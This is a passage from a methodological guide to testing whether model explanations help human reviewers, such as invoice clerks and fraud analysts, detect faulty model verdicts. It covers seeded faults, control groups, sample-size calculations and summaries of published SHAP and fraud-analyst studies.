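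Satisfaction can rise even when an explanation contains nothing useful. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), all participants assessed the same unfair model, but some saw more supposedly explanatory information. None of this information concerned the model's fairness or inner workings. Participants who saw all of it trusted the model more, agreed with it more and were more satisfied with the information. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people would willingly use a display every day.

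### Time and reading behaviour

The time a clerk spends on an output helps to explain a detection score. If a clerk misses a fault after three seconds, they probably never looked for the sign. If they miss it after two minutes, the sign may be absent or hard to interpret. A designer should therefore report times separately for hits, misses and false alarms, along with the number of faults found per hour. Suppose clerks need 100 minutes for the 200 outputs with presentation A and 140 minutes with B. They would find about seven faults an hour with either, and would have to work longer to get B's higher hit rate.

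Logs of what people do on the screen can add detail. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people as they used a chatbot that gave planted misinformation to help them rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The over-reliance score for the article and the trip was the share of planted errors left in a person's finished work.

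When planning the trip, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they pasted. They also tended to read the task page first. When ranking equipment, some people with high scores went back to the chatbot's answer for almost every item, while those with low scores read it and then finished on their own.

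These patterns are better for generating ideas than for scoring individuals. The team found 154 clusters of behaviour, kept 54 that passed its checks, and linked 18 of those to unusually high or low over-reliance. Some clusters were small (one had only seven people), and the patterns differed between tasks. Copying is also close to over-reliance by definition, because anyone who pastes the chatbot's text unchanged keeps its errors.

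A clerk approving invoices doesn't copy anything, so the manufacturer would need other indicators, such as whether the clerk opened the ledger entry before approving and whether the explanation changed the clerk's first answer. The manufacturer could use seeded faults to check which indicators predict missed faults.

Asking people to think aloud while they work can reveal what they noticed, but it may also change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while making their own judgements about the meals, 8 preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, whereas most people who had worked in silence preferred the other explanation. The team suspects that talking made people think harder about the explanations. Designers can use think-aloud sessions to find confusing parts of a display, but should measure hits and false alarms while people work silently.

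## Designing and running a test of a presentation

The manufacturer's clerks currently see each invoice with the model's verdict and no explanation. A developer proposes adding either a bar chart of feature attributions or the matching entry from the payment ledger. The developer can use hits and false alarms to judge which screen works better only if the screen is the sole difference between the groups of clerks and the test resembles the real queue.

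### State the decision

The manufacturer should first write down the choice it faces. If it is deciding whether to put the chart on the clerks' screen, it should measure hits, false alarms and time taken. Asking whether the chart is a good explanation is likely to lead to a questionnaire instead. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 0.7 per cent of the papers it reviewed included a test of their explanations on people. Many of those tests only asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or whether they preferred it to one that was plainly worse.

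Tests with professionals can also fail to measure whether an explanation improves detection. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated a new kind of explanation above a list of features. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a bank-fraud system whose analysts found SHAP charts slow to interpret and said that written summaries helped them form a first hypothesis faster. These responses are good reasons to test written summaries, but they don't show that the summaries help analysts catch more fraud.

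The manufacturer also needs to decide how large an improvement would matter. If 2 per cent of invoices are faulty, 1,000 invoices contain 20 faults. Raising the hit rate from 60 to 75 per cent would catch three more of them, which at €400 per fault would save €1,200. If the new screen adds ten seconds to each invoice, the extra time costs about €83. An improvement much smaller than 15 points would therefore pay for itself, but detecting it would take a much larger test.

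### Plant the faults and choose sound cases

The team trains a copy of the model with a known fault and uses the spurious score to confirm that this copy relies on the planted signal and that a sound copy doesn't. The team then runs invoices through the faulty copy and collects the wrong approvals and their explanations. Changing a correct verdict by hand would be quicker, but the explanation would still be for the original verdict.

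A few clerks should try the planted cases without seeing any model explanations. If they catch nearly all of them, no screen can do much better. If they catch almost none, the team should check that at least one of the new screens shows some sign of the fault.

Sound cases need as much care, because clerks may learn to tell them from faulty ones by how the team made them. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four kinds of explanation for security analysts, using alerts based partly on real threat patterns and partly on harmless events generated by the researchers. If most of the harmless alerts are artificial and most of the threats are not, an analyst could do well by spotting the artificial ones. The manufacturer can avoid this by taking sound and faulty cases from the same months and suppliers. Some sound cases should also look odd, for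 example two genuine orders for the same parts in one week.

### Vary only the presentation

Every group should see the same invoices and verdicts, as in the apartment experiments. Four groups would answer the manufacturer's question.

| Group | What clerks see with the invoice and verdict | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing else | Shows how well clerks do now |
| Uninformative explanation | "The model compared this invoice with earlier ones" | Shows the effect of having any explanation on the screen |
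| Chart | Feature attributions | Tests the first proposal |
| Ledger | The matching ledger entry | Tests the second proposal |

Without a group that uses the model without explanations, the test can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the model. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier study of five anaesthetists for this reason. The anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model and its explanations than on their own, but nobody tested them with the model alone.

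The second group is needed because an extra panel may make people slow down and think, whatever it contains. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gave one group maps that highlighted visually striking parts of each picture but revealed nothing about the model. According to the paper, earlier studies lacked such a control.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, showed how a test can benefit from including a group that gets "empty" explanations, which contain no new information. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for hypothetical couples and single people to claim US Social Security payments. During ten practice problems, a third of the participants got useful explanations, a third got empty ones, and a third got none. Everyone then did ten more problems without help. People who had received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty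 ones (p = 0.0025), but their errors did not differ significantly from those of people who had received none (p = 0.073). Participants were equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations.

An uninformative explanation is hard to write because it should take about as long to read as a real one and seem just as plausible, without helping the reader. In a chess study by the same team, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), participants already knew that the computer recommended the best move, so the explanation "This move is the most advantageous" added nothing. The useful explanation was that the move attacked the king and rook at once.

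### Choose and pay the participants

The participants should be clerks who do this work. If the manufacturer has too few, it can use accounting students to compare the screens first, then repeat the main comparison with its own clerks. Even a handful of experts can show where a display confuses people. *From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) describes case studies in which three fraud analysts used a fraud-investigation tool to explore clusters of anomalies and write new detection rules. Three people are too few to estimate how much a tool would raise the hit rate of analysts in general.

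How people are paid can affect how hard they try. In a pilot of the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues gave people a bonus for each puzzle they solved without a mistake, and people stopped taking care once they had made a mistake. The team then changed the rule so that each mistake cost a fifth of the bonus for that puzzle.

### Preregister and analyse

Four groups give six pairs to compare. If the screens made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 per cent level would still be about one in four. The team should therefore specify its main comparison, the measure, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the method of analysis before collecting data.

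A preregistered hypothesis can predict an effect without predicting its direction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted only that the presentation would affect how well people corrected the model's mistakes, because they could see reasons for an effect either way. They also required participants to answer a question about the model before starting, to check that the participants had understood the instructions.

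The analysis has to allow for differences between clerks and between invoices. One suitable model is

z(chance of a flag) = a + b × fault + c × chart + d × fault × chart + clerk + case

"Fault" is 1 for a faulty invoice and 0 for a sound one, "chart" is 1 if the clerk saw the chart, and z is the function used to calculate d′. The number b is clerks' sensitivity without the chart, and d is how much the chart changes it. A positive c means the chart makes clerks flag more sound invoices. The last two terms allow for some clerks flagging more than others and some invoices being flagged more often.

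Leaving the term for cases out of the analysis can make a result look more general than it is. If every clerk sees the same five faults and the chart happens to make one of them obvious, the chart will appear to help with faults in general. Giving each clerk five faults from a pool of 40 makes this less likely.

### Work out the sample size

Suppose the manufacturer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60 to 75 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level. If every judgement were independent, the number of faulty cases needed in each group would be

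n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. This gives about 152.

Judgements by one person are not independent, because a careful clerk tends to catch most faults and a careless one tends to miss them. To correct for this, the team multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of faulty cases per clerk and r is the correlation between judgements by the same clerk. With five faulty cases each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. Each group then needs about 274 judgements of faulty cases, or 55 clerks. At 2 per cent prevalence, each clerk has to read 250 invoices to meet five faulty ones.

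| Faulty cases per clerk | Judgements of faulty cases per group | Clerks per group | Invoices per clerk at 2% prevalence | Invoices per clerk at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 274 | 55 | 250 | 50 |
| 10 | 426 | 43 | 500 | 100 |
| 20 | 730 | 37 | 1,000 | 200 |

Each clerk in two groups of 55 would read 250 invoices, for a total of 27,500. At 30 seconds an invoice, this would take about 229 hours and cost nearly €6,900 in wages. Slower work would cost far more. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of security alerts, participants took 90 to 120 minutes to complete a session with 12 alerts. Even at five minutes an alert, each analyst would need almost 21 hours for 250 alerts.

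Giving each clerk more faulty cases helps less and less. Going from 5 to 20 reduces the number of clerks needed per group by 18 but quadruples the reading for the rest, and with this correlation each group needs at least 31 clerks however many cases each one reads. Detecting a smaller rise, from 60 to 65 per cent, would take about 530 clerks per group, though such a rise would still be well worth having at the manufacturer's prices. A test with 55 clerks per group that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that the new screen is useless.

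### Compromises

Raising the prevalence of faults is the easiest way to save time. At 10 per cent, each clerk reads 50 invoices instead of 250. But people flag more readily when faults are common, so hit rates will probably be higher than in the real queue. The comparison between screens may still hold, but a screen that works by keeping clerks alert could show no benefit if the frequent faults in the test already keep them alert. If the company plans to rank invoices by suspicion and have clerks read only the top of the list, it should use the prevalence found there. At 4 per cent, each clerk would need to read 125 invoices to see five faults.

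Alternatively, each clerk can use both screens, with different invoices on each. Half the clerks start with the old screen and half with the new one, and the team swaps the sets of invoices so that each set appears equally often on each screen. Each clerk is then compared with himself or herself, so stable differences between clerks cancel out. The number of judgements needed per screen falls to 152 × (1 − 0.2), or about 122. With five faulty cases per screen, the test needs 25 clerks, compared with 110 in two separate groups.

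This calculation assumes that the new screen helps all clerks about equally. It also assumes that using one screen doesn't change how they use the other, which is doubtful if the chart reveals the model's fault. A clerk who has learned from the chart that the model ignores "already paid" will remember it when the chart is gone.

The same design could run during normal work. A department with 12 clerks could plant one faulty invoice a day in each clerk's queue, with a safeguard to stop it from being paid, and switch each clerk to the other screen halfway through. The department would have enough judgements after 22 working days. With so few clerks, the result would apply mainly to that department.

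### Students judging alerts

Experiments on fraud and alert review show how much these choices can matter. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), 159 participants, mostly students, judged whether a model's alerts were correct.

In the first experiment, 102 students each judged ten alerts from a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They then judged the same alerts again with SHAP charts. Their accuracy was 59 per cent without the charts and 61 per cent with them. The team ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and concluded that any effect was below 5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence of little or no effect than a non-significant result would be. But the students had already answered before they saw the charts, so they may have been inclined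 to keep their answers. The team also treated 978 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from about a hundred students.

The second experiment dealt with the first problem. Two groups, 57 people in all, judged two sets of alerts from a model that predicted school grades. One group saw charts with the first set, and the other saw them with the second. Again the charts made no significant difference to accuracy, but the result was much less precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect ran from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

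The charts did change what people thought about. For one alert, 11 of the 29 people who saw a chart mentioned the pupil's absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw no chart. Measuring only attention would therefore have made the charts look successful.

### Professional fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a more realistic task. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real orders from an online shop, all of them hard for the shop's model to classify. The researchers had chosen the orders so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, according to one of three methods.

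| What analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Time per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |
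| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, though the improvement over the score alone was not significant.

The high share of fraud affected these figures. The hit and false-alarm rates imply that the analysts refused only 19 to 26 per cent of orders, although half were fraudulent. Even if every refusal had been right, their accuracy could not have exceeded about 76 per cent. The ranking also depends on the share of fraud. If 15 per cent of orders had been fraudulent and the hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been higher with explanations (78 to 81 per cent) than with the details alone (77 per cent).

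### The same analysts under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, the only ones available. They used the real fraud rate among such orders, 15 per cent, and 500 orders for each display. The analysts could now pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as in their normal job. Two new displays served as controls. One showed features picked at random, and the other showed irrelevant facts, such as whether the price contained a 4.

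The team also replaced accuracy with the share of revenue lost through mistakes. They estimated that refusing a genuine $100 order costs the shop $80 on average. Half the time the customer doesn't pay another way, which loses the $100 sale, and one time in ten the shop loses future business worth $300. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. Each sound order is worth four times its price, including future business, so

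share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of sound orders refused + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all sound orders)

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Revenue lost | Time per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds |
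| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds |
| Details, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds |

This time, the score made the analysts more accurate as well as faster. They were more accurate because they raised fewer false alarms, but these are the cheaper kind of mistake, so lost revenue hardly changed. None of the explanations significantly improved any measure of the analysts' decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Yet the analysts were sure of their decision 36 per cent of the time with LIME, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone.

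Analysts had about the same accuracy and losses with random or irrelevant features as with genuine explanations. However, they reported less confidence with these features and rated the information as worse. The irrelevant features were therefore an imperfect control, because analysts found them less plausible than the genuine explanations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues present the two studies as reaching opposite conclusions about explanations. They write that the earlier study found a significant gain in accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported no significant gain over the score alone in that study. The results differ more clearly on the score, which lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second. The fraud rate alone doesn't explain this difference, because recalculating the first study's results for 15 per cent fraud still leaves accuracy lower with the score (72 per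 cent) than without it (77 per cent). The cause remains unclear because the second study changed several things at once and its analysts had done the task before.

The second study is also weaker evidence about detection than its 500 orders per display suggest, because only about 75 of those orders were fraudulent. With so few, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more in the hit rate, even at the lenient 10 per cent significance level that the team used. The hit rate was 9 to 11 points lower with the three genuine explanations than with the score alone. This difference could be due to chance, or the explanations could have made the analysts miss more fraud.

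The sequence of the displays is another possible cause. The analysts saw the details alone first, then the score, then SHAP, and the random and irrelevant features last. The share of orders they refused fell from 22 per cent at the start to about 13 per cent with the last two displays. They may have been reacting to the explanations, or they may have become more willing to approve orders as the experiment went on.

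The time saved by the score also depends on the team's assumption that passing an order to a senior colleague adds ten minutes. The analysts passed on 5.9 per cent of orders without the score and 2.2 per cent with it, and that difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order.

Even this test differed somewhat from normal work. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said it was less stressful because there were far fewer orders to review. Some analysts checked the explanations more thoroughly than they might have on live orders, which could have made reviewing with explanations look slower than it would be in practice. Analysts also get regular feedback on their mistakes in their real jobs, and with that feedback they might have learned to use the explanations better over time.

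### Common errors and their signs

| Error | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The planted faults are too obvious | People with no explanation catch nearly all of them, or far more of them than of natural faults | Add natural faults that the company found later |
| Faults are too common | People flag much less than the true share, or flag more and more as they notice how common faults are | Use the real rate, or repeat the main comparison at that rate |
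| The test lasts one session | Hit rates or times change steadily, and the gap between screens shrinks | Vary the order and test again after some weeks of use |
| Lay people stand in for experts | The benefit shrinks among the more experienced participants | Give the same cases to a small group of experts |
| The explanation leaks the answer | People can pick out the faulty cases from the explanation alone | Produce all the explanations by the same automatic method |

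Some of these signs have other causes. A falling hit rate may mean people are tired, and a gap between students and clerks may come from the clerks' knowledge of particular suppliers. The remedies in the last column can help tell the causes apart. For example, if the new screen helps students but not clerks on the same invoices, the manufacturer should rely on the clerks' results.

A researcher who writes the explanations and knows which cases are faulty can easily leak the answer by accident, for example by making the explanations for those cases vaguer or longer. To check, the team can show a few people the explanations without the invoices and ask them to guess which cases are faulty. If they do better than chance, the team should find out what gave the answer away.

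Sometimes the explanation is supposed to reveal the answer. A ledger entry that reads "already paid: yes" would let anyone pick out a duplicate, which is why the manufacturer wants to show it. The test misleads only if its ledger is better than the real one. Suppose clerks catch 95 per cent of duplicates when the entry appears and 60 per cent when it doesn't. If every duplicate in the test has an entry, but the real search finds the entry for only four in five, clerks will catch 95 per cent of duplicates in the test and 88 per cent in real use.
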